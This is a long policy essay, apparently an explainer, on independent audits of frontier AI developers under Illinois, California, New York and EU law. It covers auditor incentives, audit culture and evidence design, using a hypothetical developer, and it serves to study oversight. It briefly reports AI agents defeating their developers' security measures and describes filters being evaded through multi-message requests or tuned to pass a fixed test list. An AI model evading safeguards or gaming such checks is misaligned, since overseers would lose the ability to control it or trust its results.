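SB 813 adds a credential for AI auditors. An auditor can apply to become an "independent verification organization" by showing expertise in assessing AI risks, and the state can later suspend or withdraw the title. Critics and supporters disagree about whether private verifiers would compete by being rigorous or by being lenient. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company needs an audit to develop or operate an AI system in California.

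Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a covered audit before they passed the bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that an earlier version defined a covered audit as an assessment of whether a system met the minimum safety, efficacy, reliability or security requirements of state law. The final version refers to internal controls, processes and systems. Under the final version, Larch could keep excellent records of who approves a release and get a good audit result while its model remained dangerous.

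### What an audit is worth in a Californian lawsuit

Across the same drafts, lawmakers steadily reduced the legal protection an audit gives a developer. Suppose a criminal uses Larch's model to hurt people, and the victims sue Larch. Under an early version, Larch could have defended itself by proving that an approved private body had certified the model at the time. Under a later draft, the court would have presumed that Larch had taken reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. Under the enacted law, an audit performed to a recognised standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a case.

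Mondaq considers the phrase unclear but thinks courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That seems likely when the auditor found little wrong. If the auditor had warned Larch about the weakness the criminal used, the victims would presumably want the jury to read the report. The law therefore gives companies some reason to commission an audit if they have been careful and to avoid one if they suspect bad news. Failing to meet a standard under SB 813 does not by itself make a company liable.

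### The registry's deadline and the November recommendations

On 18 September Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cited AI agents that had defeated their developers' security measures and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI products. The order brought forward the deadlines in both laws. Mondaq gives the registry's new deadline as both 1 May 2027 and 1 December 2027. The December date is almost certainly right, because Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026) assigns 1 May to the application requirements and criteria for the voluntary credential, and 1 December to the registry. Mondaq also reports that the order moved some deadlines up by about a year, which fits the December date because AB 1405 had given the agency until January 2029 to open the registry.

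The order also asked for recommendations by 16 November on stronger measures, including auditors on site at frontier developers and outside verification of their safety frameworks. Newsom released the recommendations on 18 November. An expert panel of Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich advised on them. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards and require companies to undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. They would also let the state order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency.

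If lawmakers adopted these ideas, California would go well beyond Illinois. Auditors would need licences, which the state could revoke, and officials might assign auditors to developers instead of letting developers choose, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports. State standards would also address a weakness in Illinois, where developers largely write their own criteria. But the recommendations have no legal force. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign them.

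### New York requires disclosure, not audits

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, and the legislature then amended it through S.8828. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the amended Act as following the same core template as the laws of California and Illinois. Developers must publish information about how they manage catastrophic risks, including their safety protocols and risk assessments, and report critical incidents to the state. KPMG (2026) lists annual independent audits among the requirements that Illinois adds, so a developer can comply with the RAISE Act without hiring an auditor.

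### Outside evaluators under the EU AI Act

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because they all generally rely on developers to assess and disclose their own risks. The EU Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. The developer must evaluate such a model, including through adversarial testing (deliberately trying to make it misbehave), but the Act lets the developer's own staff do this work.

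The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models sets further requirements for developers who choose to sign it as a way to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as a comparable model already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when they decide whether the risk is acceptable. This second exception is a sensible response to the shortage of evaluators, but it also gives developers a reason not to search hard for one.

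These outside evaluations are not audits. The European Commission's AI Office comes closest to auditing conduct, because it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larch, 3% would be $600 million, or 600 times the Illinois maximum for a first violation.

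### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

In August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act (DSA), which made it subject to yearly audits. The duties that come with designation begin four months after the Commission notifies a company, so OpenAI's should start around December 2026. The first audit would normally follow within about a year. OpenAI will have to hire and pay an independent auditor to check whether ChatGPT meets each of its duties under the DSA. One of these is to assess and reduce risks such as the spread of illegal content, harm to minors and damage to elections.

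OpenAI will send the report to the Commission and a national regulator, and later publish a version of it. Fines for breaching the DSA can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover. But the audit will cover a service that the public uses, so the auditor generally won't check whether OpenAI tested an unreleased model for biological risks or followed its own safety framework. An auditor in Illinois could therefore find serious problems even if OpenAI passed every part of its DSA audit.

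| Law | Duty | Auditor or evaluator | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly audit from 2028 of the developer's framework and disclosures | A competent third party that the developer chooses, with no shared financial interest | The developer, which sends redacted copies to two state offices and publishes one | Up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one |
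| California AB 1405 and SB 813 | No audit duty for developers; auditors must register from 2029 | A registered auditor, with an optional state credential | The company that commissions the audit | Auditors can lose their registration and face referral to the attorney general |
| New York RAISE Act | Disclosure and incident reports from 2027, but no audit | None | None | None for going without an audit |
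| EU AI Act and code of practice | Model evaluations; signatories of the code also use outsiders, with exceptions | Qualified independent evaluators that the developer appoints | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the Act |
| DSA, as it applies to ChatGPT | Yearly audit of the service's DSA duties | An independent auditor that OpenAI hires | OpenAI, which sends the report to the Commission and a national regulator, then publishes a version | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover for breaching the DSA |

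## Choosing and paying the auditor

Under the Illinois law, Larch will choose and pay its own auditor. This is the usual arrangement. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that in every audit market they knew of, the client hired the auditor directly. An auditor hired this way may come to report what the client wants, even without a bribe.

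### How the client's wishes reach the report

Suppose two firms bid for Larch's audit. One plans to rerun the biology tests and trace every release decision. The other plans to read the policies and interview staff, for half the fee and in a third of the time. Larch may choose the second firm because it is cheaper and less disruptive, without thinking about leniency. The losing firm will probably plan a lighter audit next time.

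The winner wants Larch to renew the contract. Suppose Larch's future business is worth $10 million in profit to the auditor, and reporting the early release as a breach would raise the chance of losing that business by 40 percentage points. Honesty then costs the auditor $4 million on average. If there is only a 5% chance that anyone would ever discover a softened report, the auditor would have to stand to lose more than $80 million on discovery before honesty paid. In general, softening a report pays when

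(added chance of losing the client) × (value of the client) > (chance of discovery) × (loss on discovery)

If the auditor also sells Larch consulting or security work, it has more income to lose and is under more pressure to be lenient, a problem accounting firms have long had. Even if Larch makes no threats, the auditor knows that rivals would take the work and that the few other frontier developers will hear how it treated Larch. Companies do switch auditors, as the social network X did under the DSA, although a switch does not prove that the company wanted a more lenient one.

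Many auditors would report honestly anyway, but they may win less work. Bias can also be unintentional. Duflo and colleagues cite research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but the ban does not stop a client from rewarding a lenient report with another contract the next year.

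### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence that changing how auditors are chosen and paid can change their behaviour comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire certified auditors, who visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the plant and the state regulator. The regulator could decertify an auditor for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But plants that disclosed a fee paid about 24,000 rupees on average (roughly $480), while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use and barely reviewed them.

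Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they picked at random, in 2009 and 2010. The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
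- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically within two weeks. They measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the repeat reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the difference by the standard deviation of the repeat readings, a measure of how much they vary. They averaged the results separately for water and air, then averaged those two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the repeat readings exactly scored zero.

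Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of plants met the limit for airborne particles, including 73% with readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. The colleges found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit. The auditors had apparently made up readings that were just good enough to pass.

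Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the improvement did not come from attracting better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the comparison group about six months after the last audit visits. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small enough to be chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group influenced the estimate. Capping the top 1% of readings nearly halves it, to 0.11, though the researchers had good reasons to think those readings were genuine.

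Almost all the reductions came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. This is probably because the worst polluters had the most to fear from more honest audits. When the regulator's own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the plant's utilities in over 70% of cases. For readings less than 1.5 times the limit, it did so in under 10%.

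Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300. They introduced the parts as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. The bonuses probably helped, because the pollution that auditors reported rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses began. The researchers also expect the parts to depend on each other. Auditors could keep a higher fee without doing more work if nobody rechecked their readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if plants chose their own auditors.

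### What carries over to AI developers

The result most relevant to AI is that the same firms wrote more honest reports when their clients lost control over hiring and pay, and nothing about that is specific to pollution. The repeat checks are harder to copy because they depended on auditors and checkers measuring the same things with the same procedures. A second auditor could compare the same two dates at Larch, and could rerun the biology test if Larch had kept that version of the model. But if two auditors disagreed about whether Larch's safeguards were adequate, a third opinion would not settle the question. A bonus for agreeing with the checker would then pay auditors to guess each other's opinions.

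Random assignment also needs a reasonable number of auditors. In the experiment's first year, 42 audit firms worked at the plants in the study, and more auditors volunteered for the new system than it needed. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised nonprofits and government institutes have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety. If four organisations could audit Larch and two had close ties to it, a random draw would add little. But there are also few developers to audit, so a small panel might be enough.

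An auditor would need months to understand Larch's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where learning about a client takes a lot of work, as it does in financial auditing. They also expect auditors to guard their reputations more carefully in a market with few firms, but warn that recent American history shows concern for reputation is not enough without oversight.

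### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks also paid them to grade bundles of loans that the banks sold to investors. Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that a bank that could not get the top grade, AAA, from one agency would go to a more compliant competitor. An agency lost business immediately if it refused, but it could give in and face no serious consequences for years, and investors and lenders bore much of the loss.

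Scholl, a policy researcher, was writing an opinion piece, but two studies cited by Duflo and colleagues support the central point. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams within one agency and found that the team monitoring existing ratings judged loan bundles more accurately than the more business-oriented team that issued the ratings. Differences between the teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Neither result shows how much the ratings contributed to the crisis, but both are what one would expect if fees influence judgement.

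The agencies also had government approval, which matters for AI because the leading proposal for private oversight relies on government licences to keep competing verifiers honest.

### Licensed verifiers that compete for developers

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) first set out this proposal, and Hadfield and Clark (2023) developed it in *Regulatory Markets*. Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system would regulate. They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write detailed rules for AI, and that the industry bodies with this knowledge do not answer to voters.

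Hadfield and Clark propose dividing regulation between the government and private regulators. The government decides what outcome it wants, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents among self-driving cars. It then licenses several private regulators, and companies must buy oversight from one of them. The private regulator writes detailed requirements, monitors its clients and can penalise them. The government checks whether the private regulators are achieving the outcome and can withdraw their licences. Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will produce better tools, such as software that continually samples a bank's transactions, but they do not think the model suits every problem.

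The policy nonprofit Fathom promotes a system in which "independent verification organisations" check AI systems against outcomes that the government sets. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a voluntary scheme that gives developers who join a mark of trust and clearer legal treatment. Connecticut has authorised a pilot with up to five verifiers. According to LawAI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, the verifiers' certificates would help companies in court but not fully shield them.

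The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make verification compulsory for the largest developers. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee. Under the bill text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), developers would still pick their verifiers, but a Commerce Department official would license verifiers and write rules on their conflicts of interest. The official would have to revoke a verifier's licence if the models it verified exceeded an acceptable level of catastrophic risk, unless the verifier showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This rule is sensible because it gives verifiers a reason to put bad news in writing. According to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a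 federal watchdog would also report each year on whether verifiers remained independent of the industry.

Scholl argues that such a market would reward speed and leniency. A verifier that demanded more than the legal minimum would lose clients, so the remaining verifiers would demand only the minimum and compete on price and turnaround. Customers might not correct this. Someone buying a building wants strict fire inspections because they could lose the building, but a company buying an AI model might prefer a lightly checked one because most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

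The main safeguard against this is the threat of losing a licence. But if there are only a few verifiers, a government may hesitate to close one. Scholl notes that governments have deliberately kept large accounting firms in business because so few would remain. Catastrophes are also so rare that a government that waited for them would struggle to tell careful verifiers from lax ones. If a careful verifier's clients had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a lax verifier's clients a 1 in 100 chance, the lax verifier would still have about a 90% chance of a clean record after ten years (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), compared with 99% for the careful one. The FRONTIER Act would also require officials to revoke a licence when a verifier's methods became obsolete. But officials would need to understand the methods to judge this, and one argument for private verifiers is that governments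 lack that knowledge.

Supporters expect competition to have the opposite effect. Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* predicts a "race to the top" in the quality of evaluations. That could happen if whoever chose the verifiers rewarded rigour, but the banks that chose credit rating agencies did not. After Scholl's article appeared, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) pointed out that the public knew about that summer's AI hacking incidents only because the companies disclosed them. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny, but it does not show that verifiers competing for clients would be strict.

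Fathom goes further and concedes that a competitive market suits voluntary checks on lesser harms better than compulsory checks, and it wants verification for catastrophic risks to be compulsory. Scholl's objection is therefore strongest for the catastrophic risks that frontier safety audits are supposed to cover.

Scholl also argues that random assignment, a remedy discussed for credit ratings, would destroy the competition that is supposed to drive innovation. The Gujarat experiment suggests otherwise, because its auditors did not compete for plants, yet the most accurate earned 50% more than the least accurate. A regulator could give better auditors more work or higher fees while keeping developers out of the choice. Anthropic (2026) proposed something similar in its June policy framework. Government agencies would rate evaluators on criteria such as the rigour of their public reasoning,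 and could then assign the best to developers at random, particularly when the stakes were high. Anthropic wrote that this would discourage "evaluator shopping", though for now it chooses its own evaluators.

### Other ways to choose and pay

Each alternative removes some of the client's influence.

| Arrangement | What it fixes | What it costs or leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Assignment by a regulator | The developer cannot shop for a lenient auditor or threaten to replace a strict one | The regulator needs expertise and protection from political pressure, and has few auditors to assign |
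| Pooled levy on developers | The auditor's fee does not come directly from the company it judges | Someone must set and distribute the levy, and developers can still shop if they choose the auditor |
| Philanthropic funding | The auditor needs no fee from developers and can start without a new law | Donors have their own aims and may leave, and developers still control access |
| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if a careless audit misses a costly risk | Insurers know little about AI risks and cannot cover the largest losses |
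| Compulsory rotation | No client can offer an auditor work indefinitely | Each new auditor must learn the company's systems, and a lenient reputation can still win the next client |

A small levy would be enough. If five developers each had Larch's revenue of $20 billion, a levy of 0.1% would raise $100 million a year, enough for 50 audits at $2 million each. Lawmakers would have to keep the developers from controlling the fund, because otherwise auditors would need to please the developers as a group instead of a single client.

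Donors can have interests too. Fortune (2026) lists Fathom and an AI insurer, the AI Underwriting Company, among the funders of AVERI, which also accepts money from current and former non-executive employees of frontier developers. Their interests matter less than they would for an auditor, because AVERI does not carry out audits. Even METR, which refuses fees from developers, depends on them for access.

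LawAI prefers compulsory liability insurance, because an insurer that misjudged a developer would lose its own money. This gives insurers a better incentive than ordinary auditors have, but they may lack the information to act on it. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers cannot see which models their customers use or whether the promised controls exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no good way to verify customers' defences, so they priced the risk but did little to reduce it. Insurance also gives too little protection against the worst cases, because an insurer whose policy pays out at most $5 billion loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $5 billion or $500 billion.

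The evidence for rotating auditors is weak. US lawmakers left rotation out of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which overhauled the oversight of company auditors, even though three former heads of the US securities regulator had testified in favour. Duflo and colleagues found widespread false reporting in Gujarat even though the state limited audit firms to three consecutive years at a plant. Rotation may still help as part of a larger package of reforms, but plants in Gujarat continued to choose their next auditor.

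Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular way of paying auditors because so few studies have tested the alternatives. To check dates, logs and test scores, a government could copy most of the Gujarat system, with a levy, a small panel of approved auditors, assignments lasting several years and repeat checks on a random sample. For judgements about whether safeguards are adequate, it could assign a second auditor and require both to publish their reasons, so readers could at least see where they disagreed.

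## What the auditor checks, and why audits drift toward paperwork

An auditor with no reason to please Larch can still pass a dangerous model, because an audit only finds departures from its criteria. Suppose Larch releases a model whose answers would help a novice make a biological weapon. Larch ran its biology test on time, but the questions were out of date, so the model scored 58, below the threshold of 60. Larch also added a filter that stops 97% of the 500 dangerous requests on its own list, but people who spread a request over several innocent-looking messages get past it a third of the time. An auditor could judge this release by four kinds of criteria.

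| Kind of criterion | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | The model gives novices no usable help with a biological weapon | Fail |
| Tested safeguard | The filter stops at least 95% of dangerous requests | Pass on Larch's list, fail against skilled attackers |
| Documented process | Larch has a written procedure for biology tests, a manager responsible for it and a yearly review | Pass |
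| Company's promise | Larch tests every model before release and holds back any that scores above 60 until safeguards work | Pass |

The public cares most about the outcome, but an auditor cannot observe it directly. Nobody can ethically ask novices to build a weapon, and a real attack might come years after the audit or never. The auditor would have to test the safeguard and infer the rest. Suppose the auditor makes 300 attempts to get past the filter and all of them fail. A filter that let through 1% of attempts would still produce that result about one time in twenty (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 1%. If malicious users made 10,000 attempts a year, a 1% rate would mean 100 successes. This estimate also assumes that the auditor's attempts are independent and as skilled as a real attacker's.

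Some faults also do not show up in the finished model. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) points out that an attacker who corrupts the training data may leave no visible trace, so an auditor has to examine how the developer collected and handled the data. The paper also suggests that developers predict a model's abilities before training it and compare the predictions with the results. An auditor needs records of the process to make the same comparison. A good audit of Larch would therefore combine several kinds of criteria, but documents and dates are by far the easiest to check.

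### What ISO 42001 and SOC 2 cover

The certificates and reports that AI developers most often show their customers mainly concern the developers' processes. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which a company governs its AI work. A certification firm checks that the company has such a system and follows it. But the company chooses which of its activities the certificate covers, sets its own objectives and decides how much risk to accept. It can also omit some of the standard's reference controls if it justifies doing so.

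A SOC 2 report is about the controls that protect a service and its data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants writes the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only security is required. The company describes its own system and chooses controls to meet the criteria, and an accounting firm examines both. A Type 1 report contains the auditor's opinion on whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year, and lists the auditor's tests and any failures. A customer can learn much more from that list than from a certificate.

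These audits matter for biological risk because a thief who copied Larch's model could remove its safeguards. But Larch could pass both without showing that its biology questions were hard enough or that its filter could withstand a skilled attacker. An ISO 42001 auditor would look for evidence that Larch had assessed the biological risk and recorded its decision, which Larch did before it released the model that scored 58.

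Franki Hackett of the accounting firm Grant Thornton warned other auditors about this kind of overconfidence, according to *Assuring AI foundation models* (2025) by ICAEW, a British accountancy body. A company may believe it is safe because it follows ISO 27001, a security standard, and buys from Microsoft, but Hackett said that what matters is how the company runs the model in its own environment.

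### Michael Power's argument

Power (1999), in *The Audit Society*, offers the best-known explanation of why auditors in so many fields end up examining paperwork. Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, was writing about the spread of audits through British public life, but his argument applies to any organisation that outsiders cannot easily watch:

1. Conduct is hard to observe. Larch's auditor arrives months after the release and was not in the room when staff chose the questions.
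2. Auditors therefore check systems of control, such as policies, approvals and internal reviews. If Larch's approval system looks sound, the auditor infers that its decisions were sound too.
3. Organisations respond by building systems that auditors can check. Larch appoints a head of compliance, writes procedures and files a signed form for every release.
4. These systems may stay apart from the real work, which Power calls decoupling. Larch's engineers carry on as before while the compliance office fills in the forms.
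5. Otherwise, the systems may reshape the work, which he calls colonisation. Larch's biologists drop open-ended experiments that might reveal a new danger, because a fixed set of questions gives a score that is easier to file.

Britain's value-for-money audits fit this pattern. They promised to examine whether public policies worked, but in practice concentrated on costs and measurable outputs, according to a summary of Power's research for the REF, the national assessment of British university research. (The REF is itself an example of the kind of exercise Power was writing about.)

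The second step of the argument is weaker for frontier developers. Bank auditors check controls because they cannot examine each of millions of transactions, but Larch releases only six models a year, and an auditor could examine each one closely. The argument applies better to Larch's internal use of AI agents, which may take millions of actions a week. An auditor of those agents has little choice but to sample their actions and rely on Larch's monitoring.

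In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern described a similar change in British higher education, where audits dealt less with students' education than with what institutions provided for it. She also gave the most quoted version of Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." This could easily happen with Larch's filter. If engineers know that the auditor will use the list of 500 requests, they can adjust the filter until it blocks those 500, and the 97% will be weak evidence of how it handles requests that are not on the list.

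Strathern later questioned whether more openness always helps. She wrote in *The Tyranny of Transparency* (2000) that "there is nothing innocent about making the invisible visible", because people with different interests decide what to reveal. Larch, for example, might publish hundreds of pages about its biology tests and nothing about the experiments its biologists gave up.

### How courts come to trust the paperwork

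Audit culture does more damage because judges and regulators often fail to see through it, as the legal sociologist Lauren Edelman spent much of her career showing. US civil rights law banned discrimination at work without specifying what employers had to do to prevent it. Employers responded with antidiscrimination policies, grievance procedures and equal opportunity offices, some of which had no real authority. Edelman, Krieger and colleagues found in *When organizations rule* that these structures became symbols of compliance, first inside organisations and then in the courts. Edelman called the process legal endogeneity, because the organisations a law is meant to control end up shaping what the law means.

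Krieger, Best and Edelman (2015), in *When “Best Practices” Win, Employees Lose*, measured how much this mattered to the people who sued. Trained law students read a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on job discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They recorded whether judges had treated a policy or procedure as evidence that the employer did not discriminate, and whether the judges had examined if it was any good. In one case, the employer's policy required an employee to report harassment to her immediate supervisor, the man she accused of harassing her. The judge acknowledged this and still ruled for the employer, writing that "any reasonable policy will do".

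Each policy that a judge accepted without real scrutiny was associated with a fall of about two-thirds in the employee's odds of winning anything. For an employee who otherwise had the sample's average chance of 43%, that would mean a chance of about 20%. The fall in the odds was only slightly larger, about 70%, when judges examined a policy and found it adequate. Judges gave no real scrutiny to about half of the policies they considered relevant.

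Krieger and colleagues could not tell whether the policies persuaded the judges or gave them a respectable reason for a decision they had already made. The pattern held when the researchers compared opinions by the same judge, and it was stronger among liberal judges, who otherwise tended to favour employees. Judges hostile to employees are therefore unlikely to explain the result. But the researchers did not know which employers had discriminated, so some rulings may have been correct.

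The same thing could happen in California if victims sue a developer and the court weighs an audit under SB 813. A judge who treated Larch's audit the way many judges treated grievance procedures might give Larch credit for managing biological risk, even though the auditor had checked only who signed the forms. The victims' lawyers would need to show the court what the auditor had left out.

### The same pattern in privacy law

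*Privacy Law's False Promise* (Waldman, 2020) applied Edelman's theory to technology companies. Privacy laws impose vague duties, such as designing products with privacy in mind, and leave compliance staff, lawyers and software vendors to work out what they mean. Waldman found that many of these people worried mainly about the risk of fines, lawsuits and bad publicity for the company, although the risk that matters under European law is the risk to the people whose data the company holds. A privacy impact assessment should identify threats to those people and consider alternatives, but a company worried only about itself can use one as a paper trail.

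Waldman interviewed engineers and privacy staff. A former Google employee recalled a manager saying that "privacy checked the boxes, so we can go ahead". Interviews like these show how a review can become a formality, but not how often this happens. Waldman also reports that many privacy staff work hard to protect users and that some companies take their procedures seriously.

In 2020 the EU's highest court struck down Privacy Shield, an arrangement under which companies sent personal data to the United States. *Digital Markets and Hidden Noncompliance* examined how more than 2,500 apps in Spain's Google Play store responded, and found discrepancies between companies' privacy policies and where their apps sent data. The researchers argue that studies based on companies' own reports may understate how often companies break the law. An auditor who read only the privacy policies could underestimate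 violations for the same reason.

### When process requirements improve conduct

Maltby disputed Power's diagnosis in a 2007 critique titled *There is no such thing as an audit society*. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discusses the criticism that he had not explained how the effects of auditing persist. He answers that they persist through the audit trail, because people who routinely produce records for auditors become disposed to produce more. But the same model led him to a milder conclusion about whether audits do harm. In *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (2021), he wrote that accounting and auditing do not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may enhance them.

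The best evidence for this milder view comes from the field that Edelman studied. Krieger and colleagues cite Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006), who studied which measures helped women and minorities become managers. Diversity training, diversity evaluations and networking programmes did little. Agreements with the US government that set goals and timetables for hiring or promotion increased the number of women and minority managers. These agreements were also paperwork, but they specified results that an outsider could count, and employers had to answer to someone who could punish failure.

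A company's self-interest can serve the public when the company has enough to lose. Waldman acknowledges that a possible fine of 4% of worldwide revenue has helped privacy staff get executives to listen. If Larch faced a fine of that size for releasing a model with weak safeguards, its compliance office might well care whether the safeguards worked.

Outcome criteria can have this problem too, as the invented pollution readings in Gujarat showed. Process records need independent checks just as much, so an auditor reviewing Larch's approvals should rerun the biology test for some releases.

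### Telling a useful record from a substitute

A record is good evidence of conduct if it would probably look different had the conduct been bad. Suppose an auditor starts out 80% confident that Larch's safeguards work, which is odds of 4 to 1. The auditor can update those odds with a standard formula:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the record if the safeguards work ÷ chance of the record if they do not)

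Suppose the auditor is 80% confident that Larch's safeguards are good. Larch's file contains a signed form confirming that the safety review is complete. If Larch would produce that form 95% of the time with good safeguards and 90% of the time with bad ones, the form raises the auditor's confidence only to 81%. Suppose the file also contains a report from outside attackers who failed to get past the filter. If they would fail 95% of the time against good safeguards but only 10% of the time against bad ones, that report alone would raise the auditor's confidence from 80% to 97%. These percentages are invented, but the auditor can ask of any document whether Larch would have it even if the safeguards were useless.

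Someone also has to act on a bad result. To check this, an auditor could ask Larch for a list of every release that its safety committee delayed or changed during the year, and ask the engineers involved whether they remember each one the same way. If the committee approved everything, the auditor would need to look at the test results to find out whether Larch's models were all fine or the committee is a formality.

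The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains a promise that illustrates the test. It covers models with "High" capability, which in biology means a model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. OpenAI must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before it deploys such a model. Staff report on the model's capabilities and safeguards, an internal advisory group reviews the reports, and the company's leaders decide.

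An auditor could easily confirm that the reports existed and came before the release. But OpenAI would have to write them whether the safeguards were strong or weak, so their existence is weak evidence about the risk. The test results inside them would be much better evidence, but the clause does not specify what rate of successful attacks would make the risk too high. OpenAI's leaders could approve a filter that stops 99% of attacks or one that stops 90%, and an auditor would struggle to call either approval a breach. OpenAI could fix much of this by writing down, before each round of testing, who will attack the safeguards, for how long, and what result would block the release.

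### Who should write the criteria

Developers have little reason to write promises they might visibly break, and Illinois will let them set their own thresholds. General standards do not fill the gap. At the event ICAEW reported on, Hackett said that so many voluntary frameworks were appearing that it was hard for auditors to avoid "cherry picking". Christopher Thomas of the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, said that standards bodies had worked on trustworthy AI for a decade without really engaging with the governance of the large models that other products build on. Government safety institutes have been learning how to test those models, but Thomas saw too little contact between them and the standards bodies.

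Manheim and colleagues propose an AI Audit Standards Board to maintain audit standards, which set out how an auditor should check a system or its developer. These are separate from standards for AI, which set out what the system or developer must do. The board would keep revising the audit standards with developers, auditors, governments and the public. It would be independent of the industry so that the standards did not simply describe what companies already do. Manheim and colleagues point to similar independent bodies in accounting, aviation, nuclear power and medicines, but warn that regulated companies have sometimes gained too much influence over standards in those fields.

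They want a permanent board mainly because fixed standards go out of date. Early audits of language models, for example, did not test whether a model could carry out a plan with many steps, because people assumed that a model that only produced text could not. In early 2023, a program called AutoGPT linked several copies of a model together to carry out such plans. An audit standard written in 2022 would have missed this risk.

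Frequent revision can make audits harder to compare. Manheim and colleagues want boards with the power to adapt, and are wary of fixed auditing procedures. But if each auditor of a frontier developer used its own methods, a developer could blame a bad result on the auditor, and customers could not compare Larch with its rivals. A board could avoid some of these problems by asking the same question in every audit, such as how often skilled attackers get dangerous biological help, while replacing the attacks every few months and keeping the new ones secret until the audit.

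## Getting access and enough evidence

An auditor who could only send questions to Larch's model would never learn why it scored 58. The auditor would need three things that Larch holds: the test questions, to see that they were out of date; the release log, to see who approved the model; and an unfiltered copy of the model, to see what it can do when the filter fails.

### What each kind of access can show

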